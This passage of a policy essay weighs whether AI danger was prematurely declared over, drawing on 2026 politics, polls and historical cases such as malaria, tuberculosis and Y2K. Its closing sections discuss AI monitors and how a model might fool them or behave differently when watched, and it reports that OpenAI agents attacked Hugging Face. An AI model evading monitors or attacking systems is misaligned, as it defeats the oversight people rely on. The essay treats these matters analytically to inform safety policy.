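Even Marcus, who argues that AI will not kill everyone, accepts that many of the people who warn of it are sincere, which they could not be if the danger were a hoax. Trump has also implied in some statements that AI needs restraining. He wrote that the only guardrail it needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and said that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The all-clear was premature because the evidence in September 2026 could have supported a claim that extinction was unlikely,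 but not a claim that there was nothing to worry about.

### Distrust is not denial

Unlike Trump, Vance did not deny the danger, though their remarks are easy to confuse. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026) quotes him as saying "there are obviously risks to AI". He said the administration was concerned about them, and he wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that would also keep the United States ahead of China. He found it "a little bit weird" that so many AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, but did not say what he thought they hoped to gain.

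Dave Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, also distrusts Amodei without dismissing his warning. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm from AI more likely, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself with Amodei in a leading role.

Distrust and denial lead to different policies. Harmless AI would need no inspection, but if AI is dangerous and the companies are unreliable, governments need more inspection, carried out by people the companies don't choose or pay. Vance's suspicion is therefore a reason to write AI rules carefully, and perhaps to reject the ones the companies propose, but not to do without rules. People move from distrust to denial when they treat a bad motive as proof that a claim is false. A locksmith has a motive to exaggerate burglary, but his claims can be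 checked against police records.

### Who profits from alarm, and who profits from calm

Critics of the AI companies suggest several motives for the companies' warnings. Marcus argues that warnings of extinction attract investors, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026. Karpf notes that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and boasting of a possible market worth $30 trillion. A company in the lead has less to lose from a slowdown than the companies behind it, and Amodei's essay presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Regulation can also protect large companies, which can afford to comply, from small ones and from developers who give their models away.

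Ball argues that the AI industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men who build things nobody else can understand, and that its warnings of extinction support this myth. On this view, the companies may be sincere and still mislead people, because they believe the myth themselves. Ball says he objects mainly to how the companies frame the question, and he is less interested in arguing about their probabilities. But people have to argue about probabilities to know how much caution AI needs. Ball's account may explain why so many people believe the companies, but it doesn't show that the warnings are false.

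Basu reports that Sacks attributes the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the September warnings were a coordinated operation linked to the election and to competition from open-source AI.

Some of what happened doesn't fit these accusations well. Coxon told the public that his employer was gambling with their lives, which would be an odd way to promote a company, and he denied that it was a marketing stunt. Trump asked why companies would request rules that would ruin them. That also counts against the theory that they profit from alarm, because a request is more credible when it would hurt whoever makes it. It is less clear how much it would hurt them. Letting in outside evaluators, the one step Anthropic took alone, hurts Anthropic far less than slowing down while its rivals carry on would.

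Other people gain from reassurance. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has called the risks of AI overblown. On 14 September he took a call from Trump on stage, and the two agreed that there was too much alarm. Nvidia makes the chips that most AI runs on, so it would sell fewer of them if companies slowed down. According to Basu, an AI boom appeals to Trump because he can point to rising share prices, huge construction projects and a lead over China. AI companies also benefit from calm when they want customers to trust a new model with their email or a regulator to let them release it.

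The likelihood ratio lets us treat both sides alike. If Huang would call the risks overblown whether or not they were, his saying so has a ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's mind. The same is true of an AI company that would warn of danger in any case. Statements against the speaker's own interests deserve more weight, such as OpenAI's admission that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Another example would be Nvidia telling customers to buy fewer chips until someone had solved a safety problem. The best evidence doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity. In the Hugging Face case, for example, the company had announced a break-in before OpenAI knew who was responsible.

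### A divided government

Trump's posts did not settle his own administration's position. In June 2026 he had signed an order on AI oversight, more than 16 months after revoking his predecessor's. ABC News reports that the government had also temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and that the Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk.

In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and that its investigation had begun that summer. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026) reported that the FTC later demanded testimony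 from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

The FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive business practices, so its investigation could reflect distrust of the companies as easily as fear that their models will cause a catastrophe. But an agency that thought AI safety was an invented problem would have little reason to ask for records of safety incidents.

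Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026, and none was law. Transformer (December 2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explains that all three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in what else they would do:

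| Proposal | Main differences |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

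The SAFE AI Act resembles Amodei's plan, except that the government would supply the evaluators, a difference that ought to interest Vance. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) set out principles for legislation and argued that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

All this activity is evidence that officials as a group have not concluded the danger is over, but it is weaker evidence that they will act in time. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress had passed it on 4 December, they would not have begun until June 2028. The AI Futures Project's forecasters think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. If it arrives a few years later than that, the delay matters much less. Downs's cycle gives another reason for speed, because a law passed while people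 are worried can remain in force after they lose interest, but a bill that is still a draft by then may never pass.

### Whether the public is complacent

Polls mostly show that the public is still concerned about AI, though people who worry about its dangers sometimes assume that the public has become complacent. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, the share of American adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and has hardly changed since. It was 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026, before the Hugging Face incident. Only 9% were more excited than concerned.

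In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it reached 47%. Pew's figures barely changed over the same years, so the drop in Gallup's figures was not a general loss of concern, though it could be a sign that people were getting used to AI.

Neither question mentions catastrophe. Someone may be uneasy about AI because of their job, their children's homework or their electricity bill. In Gallup's survey, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years. After the September warnings, pollsters asked more directly about human survival. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) is among the most detailed of these surveys. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports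 a survey of 2,140 adults that AP-NORC, a polling centre, conducted from 24 to 28 September.

| Question | Answer | Pollster |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI developing too fast? | 64% yes, 8% too slowly | AP-NORC |
| Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat | Quinnipiac |
| Which concerns you more? | 52% people using AI to do harm, 33% AI agents acting on their own | Quinnipiac |
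| Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | 86% yes | Quinnipiac |
| How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | 74% not so much or not at all | Quinnipiac |

The 73% of Americans who were at least somewhat concerned did not necessarily expect a catastrophe. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, and a person who gives extinction a 2% chance can sensibly be very concerned. When they had to choose, more Americans worried about what people would do with AI than about what AI would do by itself. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a poll released ten days after Coxon's posts, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it.

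The answer choices a poll offers also affect its results. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with Gallup's 39%. But Gallup let respondents say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did.

Quinnipiac had asked the same question in March, and the answers had changed little by the end of September. In those six months, Americans had heard about the Hugging Face break-in, Coxon's resignation and Trump's posts. If a cascade of either alarm or reassurance had spread through the public, the answers would probably have changed more. Opinions about extinction may have changed more than opinions about daily life.

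The polls also suggest how well Trump's cue worked. Ten days after his posts, 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with 76% of Democrats. Without an earlier poll that asked the same question, we can't tell how much of that gap Trump caused. But most Republicans had not adopted his view, and similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would handle AI better than the other. People are less likely to follow a party's cue on an issue where they don't trust the party, and Republican leaders were not all giving the same cue.

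EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that voters put the economy and the cost of living well ahead of AI as issues in the November midterm elections. Politicians may therefore lose few votes by ignoring AI safety, even though most voters would like more of it. Complacency could do the most damage when officials face no pressure, because they can let precautions lapse without persuading anyone that the danger is over.

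Voters did show strong feelings about one AI issue, data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities in exit polls opposed building them in their own community. Some of these voters may fear superintelligence, but data centres also use a lot of electricity, and people can object to that whatever they think about extinction. Officials could satisfy many of them by moving a data centre to another county, without changing what the models inside it can do.

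## What happened after victory was declared over other dangers

Officials who feel no pressure from voters have let precautions against many other dangers lapse. Some of those dangers came back, while others had really gone. To learn from these cases, we need to know who declared the danger over and on what evidence, which defences people then relaxed, what happened next, and how much relaxing them contributed to it.

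### Malaria

In 1955 the member countries of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a plan to eradicate malaria, which mosquitoes spread. Health workers sprayed the insides of houses with the insecticide DDT. The WHO advised countries to stop spraying once people in an area seemed to have stopped catching malaria, and then to watch for new cases.

Sri Lanka followed this advice. *Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012) reports that the country had 2.8 million cases in 1946 and only 17 in 1963, 11 of them in people infected abroad. Sri Lanka stopped spraying in 1964. Its surveillance also weakened, and more people moved around the country to mine and farm. In 1969 it had 538,000 cases.

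The 17 cases showed how well Sri Lanka was controlling malaria while it sprayed, but officials needed to know what would happen when it stopped. That depends on the basic reproduction number, which is the average number of new cases each case causes when nobody is controlling the disease. If that number is 5 and spraying cuts the actual spread to 0.5 new cases per case, each round of infections is half the size of the last, and malaria dies out. But if health workers stop spraying while six people are still infected, and nothing else slows the spread, those six cases could lead to more than 450,000 in the seventh round. Cohen and colleagues point out that ordinary control measures usually leave the basic reproduction number unchanged, however few cases remain.

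Other governments decided the danger had passed on worse evidence. In Zanzibar, spraying had cut the share of people infected with malaria from 76% in 1957 to less than 5% in 1967. Its leader, Sheikh Karume, then suspended the programme because he believed that Africans were "malaria-proof". By 1973 the share had risen to 54% on one of the two main islands. In Mauritius, officials reportedly became lax after the country was certified free of malaria. They stopped regular testing and cut back mosquito control, and malaria returned after a natural disaster.

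Cohen and colleagues found 75 resurgences of malaria in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s. Researchers had attributed 68 of them (91%) at least partly to weakened control programmes, 44 to conditions that help malaria spread, such as migration or new irrigation, and 24 to resistance to drugs or insecticides.

A programme can weaken even if nobody thinks the danger is over. Shortage of money was the most common reason, contributing to just over half of the 68 cases. In the highlands of western Kenya, the local government took over a successful spraying programme in 1957 and dropped it because it cost as much as the district's entire health budget. Researchers blamed complacency or poor management in 32 cases, but the review doesn't give separate figures for the two. Success sometimes caused the shortage of money. Foreign donors phased out their support for Thailand in 1970, after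 the share of blood tests that found malaria had fallen to 1.7%. That share rose to 8.0% within six years.

The evidence for most of these explanations is thin. Researchers had suggested 273 causes but backed only 45 with detailed analysis, though 27 of those 45 also involved weakened programmes. More convincing evidence is that malaria often declined when control programmes resumed. Madagascar brought it under control again by resuming spraying. *Resurgent and delayed malaria* describes the same sequence in Uganda, where malaria returned quickly after a successful programme ended and spraying worked again once health workers resumed it. Chance might explain a rise after spraying stops, but it is less likely to also explain the fall after spraying resumes.

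Cohen and colleagues started with resurgences and looked for their causes, so their 91% is not the chance that relaxing a programme leads to a resurgence. *A sticky situation* (Smith, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) came closer to measuring that chance by comparing countries that had tried to eliminate malaria. Malaria resurged in 36 of the 49 countries that had failed, but in only four of the 50 that had succeeded, and two of those four have since eliminated it again.

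Few of the 50 countries that eliminated malaria still do much to prevent transmission, although they still have mosquitoes that can carry it and travellers who bring it in. Thirty countries with data recorded almost 250,000 imported cases but only about 5,000 locally caught ones. Cutting back prevention was therefore usually safe once malaria had gone completely, but risky while even a few local cases remained.

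Smith and colleagues are not sure why malaria came back in some countries and not others. The successful countries were richer and had less malaria to begin with, but these differences only partly predict where it came back. Elimination may also help keep malaria away, because people who have lost their immunity usually get a fever when infected, so doctors can find and treat them before the disease spreads far.

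### Tuberculosis in New York

Governments began to spend as if tuberculosis (TB) had been beaten in New York, though no official had declared it beaten. TB is a bacterial infection, usually of the lungs, that patients can cure by taking several drugs for months. If they stop early, the bacteria can become resistant to the drugs.

By the 1960s TB survived only in small pockets of the United States, according to *Eliminating Tuberculosis* in Issues in Science and Technology, and experts wanted a plan to eliminate it by the 1980s. Instead, the federal government stopped setting aside money for TB. *The U-shaped Curve of Concern* (Reichman, 1991) reports that federal grants for TB control exceeded $20 million in 1969, and that between 1970 and 1972 the government replaced them with general grants that states could spend on other things. It puts New York City's TB spending at $40 million a year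 in 1968–1973 and about $24 million in 1978. The following year New York State ended a contract that had paid for half of the city's programme.

The number of tuberculosis patients in New York City nearly tripled from 1978 to 1992, reaching 3,811, according to *Control of tuberculosis in large cities in developed countries*. In the early 1990s, 19% of patients with laboratory-confirmed TB had a form that resisted several drugs. *Could a tuberculosis epidemic occur in London* (Hayward and Coker, 2000) puts the cost of the epidemic at more than $1 billion by 1995. That is roughly 60 times what the city's cuts were saving each year by 1978, without adjusting for inflation, though the cuts did not cause the whole epidemic.

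HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, was spreading at the same time, and it makes people much more likely to fall ill with TB. Homelessness was also rising. Brudney and Dobkin's *Resurgent tuberculosis in New York City* (1991) followed 224 TB patients admitted to a large public hospital in 1988. Half of them had HIV, and 68% were homeless or had unstable housing. The hospital discharged 178 patients who still needed treatment, and 89% of them dropped out before finishing it. Patients without AIDS or related illness were more likely to drop out, so HIV cannot explain why so few finished.

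The best evidence that the cuts did harm is that TB cases fell when the city rebuilt its programme. Frieden and colleagues' *Tuberculosis in New York City* (1995) reports that the number of patients who took their drugs while a health worker watched rose from fewer than 100 to nearly 1,300. Between 1992 and 1994 cases fell by 21%. They fell by a similar amount or more among homeless people and people with HIV, although neither homelessness nor HIV had gone away. Cases rose among the elderly and people born abroad, who had probably caught TB many years earlier. This pattern is what one would expect if the programme had stopped new infections. Hospitals and jails also did more to prevent TB from spreading, so the decline was not all due to supervised treatment.

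It is less clear that people relaxed because they thought the danger was over. Reichman believes they did, and describes a cycle in which a health programme succeeds, the need for it seems less compelling, governments withdraw the money and the disease returns. His account fits the federal cuts. But New York City nearly went bankrupt in 1975, and may have cut programmes it knew it needed because it was running out of money. *The impact of New York City's 1975 fiscal crisis* (Freudenberg, Fahs and colleagues, 2006) argues that the cuts that followed the crisis contributed to epidemics of TB, HIV and homicide.

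The city was also slow to notice its mistake. Hayward and Coker report that early in the epidemic officials did not routinely collect data on drug resistance or on how many patients finished treatment. Some wrongly assumed that TB was a problem of immigrants. Officials recognised by 1987 that they had to act but did not carry out a clear plan until 1992.

### Covid-19 in India

On 28 January 2021 India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the World Economic Forum that India had "saved humanity from a big disaster" by containing Covid-19. In the speech, published on his website, PMINDIA, he recalled predictions from early 2020 that 700–800 million Indians would be infected or that 2 million would die. On 7 March the health minister, Harsh Vardhan, said India was in the "endgame" of the pandemic (Telangana Today, *We are in the endgame of pandemic in India*, 2021). Greater Kashmir reported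 that he attached conditions, including timely vaccination.

The ministers had some evidence for their optimism. *Relative Consolidation of the Kappa Variant Pre-Dates the Massive Second Wave* reports that new cases fell from 83,809 on 15 September 2020 to 21,822 on 31 December. But a national survey in January 2021 found antibodies to the virus in only 21.4% of adults, so most people had probably never been infected. When Modi spoke, India had vaccinated 2.3 million people, less than 0.2% of its population.

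In November 2020, a parliamentary committee warned that the threat of a second wave was high even though cases were falling, according to PRS India's *Standing Committee Report Summary*. The day after Vardhan's remark, the Indian Medical Association said that such statements created a "false sense of security", Scroll.in reported. India could fairly have claimed that its first wave was over, but the evidence did not show that the pandemic was nearly over.

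After the first wave, officials eased restrictions and did less testing, and people attended large political and religious gatherings. The committee later reported that all of this contributed to the second wave, according to a summary by PRS India. From late March to June 2021, India recorded another 19 million cases, about twice as many as in the previous 12 months. Hospitals ran out of oxygen. *COVID mortality in India* (Jha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2022) estimated from a national survey that Covid-19 killed 3.2 million Indians between June 2020 and July 2021, 2.7 million of them from April 2021 onwards. If this estimate is right, the prediction of 2 million deaths that Modi had treated as refuted was too low.

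The Delta variant makes it harder to blame the ministers. It spread more easily than earlier variants and could infect people who were already immune to them. Dhar and colleagues, in *Genomic characterization and epidemiology of an emerging SARS-CoV-2 variant in Delhi, India*, found that Delta became the dominant variant in Delhi in April and May, even though many people there had antibodies. *COVID-19 pandemic dynamics in India, the SARS-CoV-2 Delta variant* attributes the second wave largely to Delta and estimates that about 32% of the population was infected in three months (plausible range 22–47%).

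India would therefore probably have had a serious second wave even if its ministers had been more cautious. But it might have been smaller, and hospitals could have had more oxygen ready. According to ETV Bharat, the parliamentary committee concluded that the authorities could have saved many lives by containing the outbreak in time. Nobody can say how many. The ministers mistakenly treated falling cases of one variant as evidence about whatever variant came next.

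### The Great Moderation

In 2003 Robert Lucas, a Nobel prize-winning economist, told the American Economic Association that the "central problem of depression prevention has been solved, for all practical purposes". He thought economists should pay more attention to long-run growth, because people had little more to gain from a steadier economy.

He calculated how little. If consumption varies around its trend by a typical fraction σ, and γ measures how much people dislike risk, then removing the variation would be worth about

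½ × γ × σ²

as a share of what people consume. Lucas took σ from American data for 1947 to 2001, where it was 0.032, and set γ to 1. The answer is about 0.05%, or 50 cents for every $1,000 that people spend. But those years did not include a depression, so the result shows how much ordinary recessions cost people, not how much it is worth to prevent a depression. Lucas was also assuming that governments would keep the policies that had made the economy stable.

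In February 2004 Ben Bernanke, then a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave a speech called "The Great Moderation". Since the mid-1980s, quarterly swings in American output had shrunk by about half, and those in inflation by about two-thirds. Bernanke considered three possible explanations, which were changes in the economy's structure, better policy and good luck. He argued that better monetary policy deserved much of the credit, which made him optimistic that the calm would last.

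The economist Hyman Minsky, who died in 1996, had explained how a long calm can make the next crisis worse. At first, borrowers are cautious and can repay the loan and the interest out of their income. When few people default, lenders accept borrowers who can pay only the interest and will need a new loan when the old one falls due. Eventually they lend to people who cannot pay even the interest and rely on a house or other asset rising in price. If prices stop rising, these borrowers have to sell, which pushes prices down and also ruins borrowers who were more cautious.

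The borrowing before 2008 followed this pattern. American mortgage debt almost doubled between 2001 and 2007. The commission that Congress set up to investigate the crisis found that some investment banks had as little as $1 of their own money for every $40 of assets, so a fall of less than 3% in asset values could wipe them out. House prices then fell by about a quarter, large banks failed or needed rescuing, and American unemployment reached 10% in October 2009.

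The safety margins that shrank belonged mostly to lenders and borrowers, many of whom had probably never heard of Lucas, so it would be unfair to blame all this on two speeches. They also had other reasons to take risks, since interest rates were low and lenders could sell a bad mortgage before the borrower defaulted. But evidence from outside this crisis supports Minsky's mechanism. Jon Danielsson, Marcela Valenzuela and Ilknur Zer studied 60 countries over about two centuries and found that long periods of unusually calm markets tended to come before heavy borrowing and banking crises.

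Lucas's claim was also more accurate than its reputation suggests. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933, compared with a tenth in 2009. Central banks and governments lent heavily and rescued banks in 2008 partly because economists had studied the mistakes of the 1930s. Economists did know a good deal about how to stop a crisis from becoming a depression, but many underestimated how likely a severe crisis still was.

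Minsky's argument can also be misused. More calm can never disprove the claim that every calm period is leading to a crisis, so someone could have kept making that claim throughout the Great Moderation, which lasted for more than 20 years. To find out whether Minsky's mechanism is operating, economists have to check whether borrowers' debts are growing faster than their ability to repay them.

### The year-2000 problem

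When a danger passes without much harm, people may conclude that nobody needed to worry. Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so engineers feared that the programs would treat 1 January 2000 as a date in 1900. Companies and governments spent several years finding and fixing the faults. The US Department of Commerce estimated the cost at about $100 billion in the United States alone.

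Very little went wrong. Some programs failed, including one at a hospital in Sheffield, England, that gave more than 150 pregnant women incorrect estimates of their risk of a Down's syndrome pregnancy. But power stations, banks and airlines kept working. Many people decided that the warnings had been a false alarm, or even that computer consultants had made them up to earn money.

The new year would have been quiet whether the repairs had worked or the fault had been harmless all along. Sceptics therefore looked at Italy, Russia and many small businesses, which had made few preparations and had few serious problems. The economist John Quiggin argued from such comparisons that it would often have been cheaper to wait and fix the programs that failed.

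This is good evidence, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. Countries that spent little often relied less on old computer systems, and they used software that American companies had already repaired. Engineers also had direct evidence that some of the danger was real, because they set the clocks on test computers forward and watched programs fail. The repairs probably prevented serious trouble in some places and were unnecessary in others, but nobody knows how much of the $100 billion was well spent.

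Nobody disputes that it was right to stop the repairs soon after the date had passed, but people disagree about what to learn from them. Someone who thinks the whole effort was a waste will be less willing to pay for the next one. Organisations could settle more of these arguments if they recorded which faults they found and what each would have done if left alone.

### Swine flu in 1976

In early 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught a flu virus similar to one that infects pigs, and one of them died. Some scientists feared a pandemic like the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918–1919. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

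The virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who advised the government, recalls in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* that no cases appeared outside Fort Dix in the following months. The government still vaccinated 43 million people. According to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*, it suspended the programme after ten weeks because early figures suggested that vaccinated people were about seven times as likely to develop Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Critics called the programme a fiasco, and some people lost confidence in public health officials.

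The government was right to stand down. Flu spreads quickly, so if the Fort Dix virus had been about to cause a pandemic, doctors would very probably have found it elsewhere within months. Several quiet months were therefore strong evidence that this virus was harmless. For dangers that grow slowly, even several quiet years are not strong evidence of safety. By December doctors could also already count injuries, which officials could compare with a pandemic that showed no sign of coming.

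It was reasonable to worry in February 1976, since nobody knew how far the virus would spread. Kilbourne says that his advice rested on what science could offer in an unprecedented situation. But some of the reasoning was weak. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, note that Kilbourne had written in 1976 that flu pandemics occur every 11 years, but in 2005 the *New York Times* reported that 37 years had passed since the last one.

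The government could have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus appeared somewhere else. Kilbourne opposed this. If the virus had spread, more people would have died because of the delay, since getting vaccinated and building up immunity takes time. As it turned out, a stockpile would have avoided nearly all the harm. The government could have thrown away the unused vaccine, whereas it had no way to undo the vaccination of 43 million people.

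### Which declarations people remember

William Stewart, the US Surgeon General from 1965 to 1969, probably never said, "It is time to close the book on infectious diseases", although writers have used the famous line for decades to illustrate complacency. Spellberg and Taylor-Blake (2013), in *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart*, searched newspapers, medical journals and records of Congress and could not find a source for it.

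The story has been traced to a 1989 conference on new viruses, where scientists complained about complacency and somebody cited a speech Stewart had given 20 years earlier. Stewart was not there. A journalist who reported on the conference put the famous words in quotation marks and said Stewart had spoken them to Congress. In a bestselling 1994 book, the same journalist dropped the quotation marks and attributed the idea to a 1967 speech to state health officials. But in that speech, Stewart had said that "warning flags are still flying in the communicable disease field".

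Stewart did want to shift attention towards cancer, heart disease and other chronic illnesses, which was reasonable because antibiotics and vaccines had left these as the main causes of death in the United States. He called for this shift in a 1968 speech that probably gave rise to the legend, but added that infectious diseases would always require vigilance. Spellberg and Taylor-Blake found that other prominent doctors and scientists, including a Nobel prize-winner, did believe that medicine had conquered infectious disease, but people remember the line invented for Stewart.

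People who collect cautionary tales look for declarations of victory that a disaster later contradicted, so they rarely repeat the ones that turned out well. In February 2022 V. K. Paul, another senior Indian official, said the country was in the "end game of the pandemic". ThePrint reported the remark mainly because Vardhan had used the same phrase a year earlier. By then most Indians had some immunity from infection or vaccination, and Paul said officials were still watching for new variants. India has not had another wave as deadly as the one in 2021. Vardhan's remark is still a standard example of complacency, while few people remember Paul's. People also rarely tell cautionary tales about smallpox, which did not return after countries stopped vaccinating against it.

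The cases described here therefore don't show how often an all-clear turns out badly. Even for malaria, reading only about the 75 resurgences would give a much gloomier impression than reading only about the 46 countries that eliminated it and kept it out. Collections of failed warnings, such as Mueller's, likewise don't show how often warnings turn out to be wrong.

People also sometimes keep up their defences after a danger becomes invisible. Cohen and colleagues point out that many countries still vaccinate most children against measles and diphtheria, though few parents have seen either disease. Health services plan and pay for this routinely, so it doesn't depend on renewed alarm each year.

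### What carries over to AI

The most useful cases for thinking about AI are those where defences were keeping the danger in check. A low rate of AI misbehaviour might mean that a model is harmless, or that it is dangerous and its safeguards work. AI companies can investigate which is true more easily than Sri Lanka could, because they can switch the safeguards off in a test, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach. If the model then misbehaves, its good record with the safeguards on is no reason to remove them.

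Like the Delta variant, a new AI model can make earlier evidence out of date. India's ministers relied on cases of older variants, and companies may rely on the behaviour of models they are about to replace. But while nobody chooses when a virus mutates, a company chooses when to train and release a model, so it can test the model first and wait if the results are bad.

Minsky's mechanism may also apply to the companies Rehberger described, which relax their checks on AI because nothing has gone wrong. If they also give their AI agents more important work, an agent's worst possible mistake becomes much more damaging, even if mistakes become rarer. In the same way, a bank that has borrowed heavily can fail from a loss it would once have survived. Nobody has shown that this is happening with AI on a large scale.

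How well these cases fit depends on which danger of AI someone has in mind:

| Danger | What people can measure | Whether they can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria | Cases, and how fast they rise when spraying stops | Usually, by spraying again |
| Tuberculosis | Cases, drug resistance and unfinished treatment | Yes, but New York took years and spent heavily |
| Banking crises | Debts and losses, though banks can hide some of them | Mostly, with public money and after years of unemployment |
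| AI fraud and hacking | Reported crimes, and how often attacks succeed in tests | Often, unless the model's weights are public |
| Loss of control of AI | Warning signs in tests and smaller incidents, but no cases of the full disaster | Only with extreme losses, or not at all |

The first four rows have much in common. A government that relaxes too early about AI fraud will see losses rise and can tighten its rules again. People will be hurt in the meantime, as they were in New York, so governments still need to be careful. But they can sometimes relax on imperfect evidence if they keep counting cases and can restore what they removed. New York stopped collecting some of the figures it needed, or had never collected them, and took five years to move from recognising the problem to carrying out a plan.

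That approach would not work for loss of control. Health workers learned that malaria would return to a place by watching it return, but it would be too dangerous to learn about loss of control that way. Unlike mosquitoes, an AI system might also behave differently when it detects that people are watching. People need evidence that it is safe to relax before they do so. Smaller incidents like the Hugging Face breach help, but people disagree about how much they reveal about a more capable system.

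Sceptics could object that malaria and tuberculosis are the wrong comparisons, because both had killed people for thousands of years before anyone declared victory, whereas no AI has caused a catastrophe. In that respect, the fear of losing control of AI is more like the fear of swine flu in 1976, which rested on a few early cases and a resemblance to something worse. The objection is fair, and the resurgence of these diseases does not show that AI is dangerous. But officials could drop the swine flu programme with confidence because a pandemic would have appeared within months. Nobody knows how long it would take for dangerous AI to become apparent, or how capable it would first have to be.

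The swine flu programme also suggests how to prepare for a danger that may not be real. The government could have made the vaccine and stored it. Similarly, governments today can train inspectors, pay for independent tests and rehearse shutting down an AI system that is out of control. If the danger turns out to be small, they will have wasted some money. Stopping AI development for years would be a much more expensive mistake, so proposing it requires stronger evidence, just as Kilbourne needed stronger evidence for vaccinating people than for making the vaccine.

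## Which indicators would justify more or less concern

In May 1980 the World Health Assembly, which governs the WHO, declared smallpox eradicated, and nobody has caught the disease naturally since. The declaration has proved correct partly because officials had decided years earlier what evidence they would need before making it.

### How officials showed that smallpox was gone

The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, who fell ill in October 1977. The WHO did not declare smallpox eradicated when he recovered. An expert committee had ruled in the early 1970s that a country must go at least two years without a case, while health workers kept looking for one, before it could be declared free of the disease. An infected person usually passes smallpox on within two or three weeks, so an outbreak would have had to go through at least 35 rounds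 of infection unnoticed to last that long.

The two years counted only if the search was good enough. Smallpox was easier to find than most diseases, because nearly everyone who caught it had a conspicuous rash and no animals carried it. Health workers went from house to house with photographs of the rash, offered rewards for reports, and sent samples to laboratories. If a district reported no suspicious rashes at all, that was a reason to doubt its search, because chickenpox also causes rashes and a working system should have found some.

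International commissions then visited countries to check the evidence, because some governments had hidden outbreaks earlier in the campaign. The commissions were not perfectly independent, since the WHO both ran the campaign and appointed them, but their members had no stake in the reputation of the country they were inspecting. A global commission signed its conclusion in December 1979. Even after the declaration, the WHO kept a reserve of vaccine and investigated rumours of new cases.

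Caution about smallpox also did harm, because the vaccine killed roughly one in a million first-time recipients. The United States stopped vaccinating children routinely in 1972, when the vaccine had become more dangerous to Americans than the disease. Smallpox still existed in other countries, but the decision was sensible because American doctors could recognise an imported case and vaccinate the people around the patient.

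### What zero reports mean

A report of zero cases is evidence of safety only if somebody would probably have found a case. If monitors have a probability d of catching each incident, the chance that they miss all of N incidents is

(1 − d)ᴺ

Suppose an AI company reports that none of its models tried to escape its control last year. If its monitors catch 90% of attempts, the chance of missing two is 1%, so there was probably at most one. If they catch 10%, the chance of missing all of them if there were a dozen is 28%, so the report offers little reassurance.

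Companies can estimate d by planting fake incidents and counting how many their monitors catch. This may make the monitors look better than they are, since planted incidents may be easier to spot than real ones. The formula also assumes that each miss is independent of the others, but a model that finds one reliable way to fool a monitor could use it every time.

The safety organisation Apollo Research applies similar reasoning to subversion, which is when a model undermines its developer's attempts to align or control it. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence to continue safely:

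- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
- Monitors would detect subversive reasoning.

The third claim is worth little without the fourth. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra's misbehaviour is harder to detect than that of earlier models, so finding no misbehaviour would be weaker evidence of safety for Astra than for its predecessor.

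### How pilots report near misses

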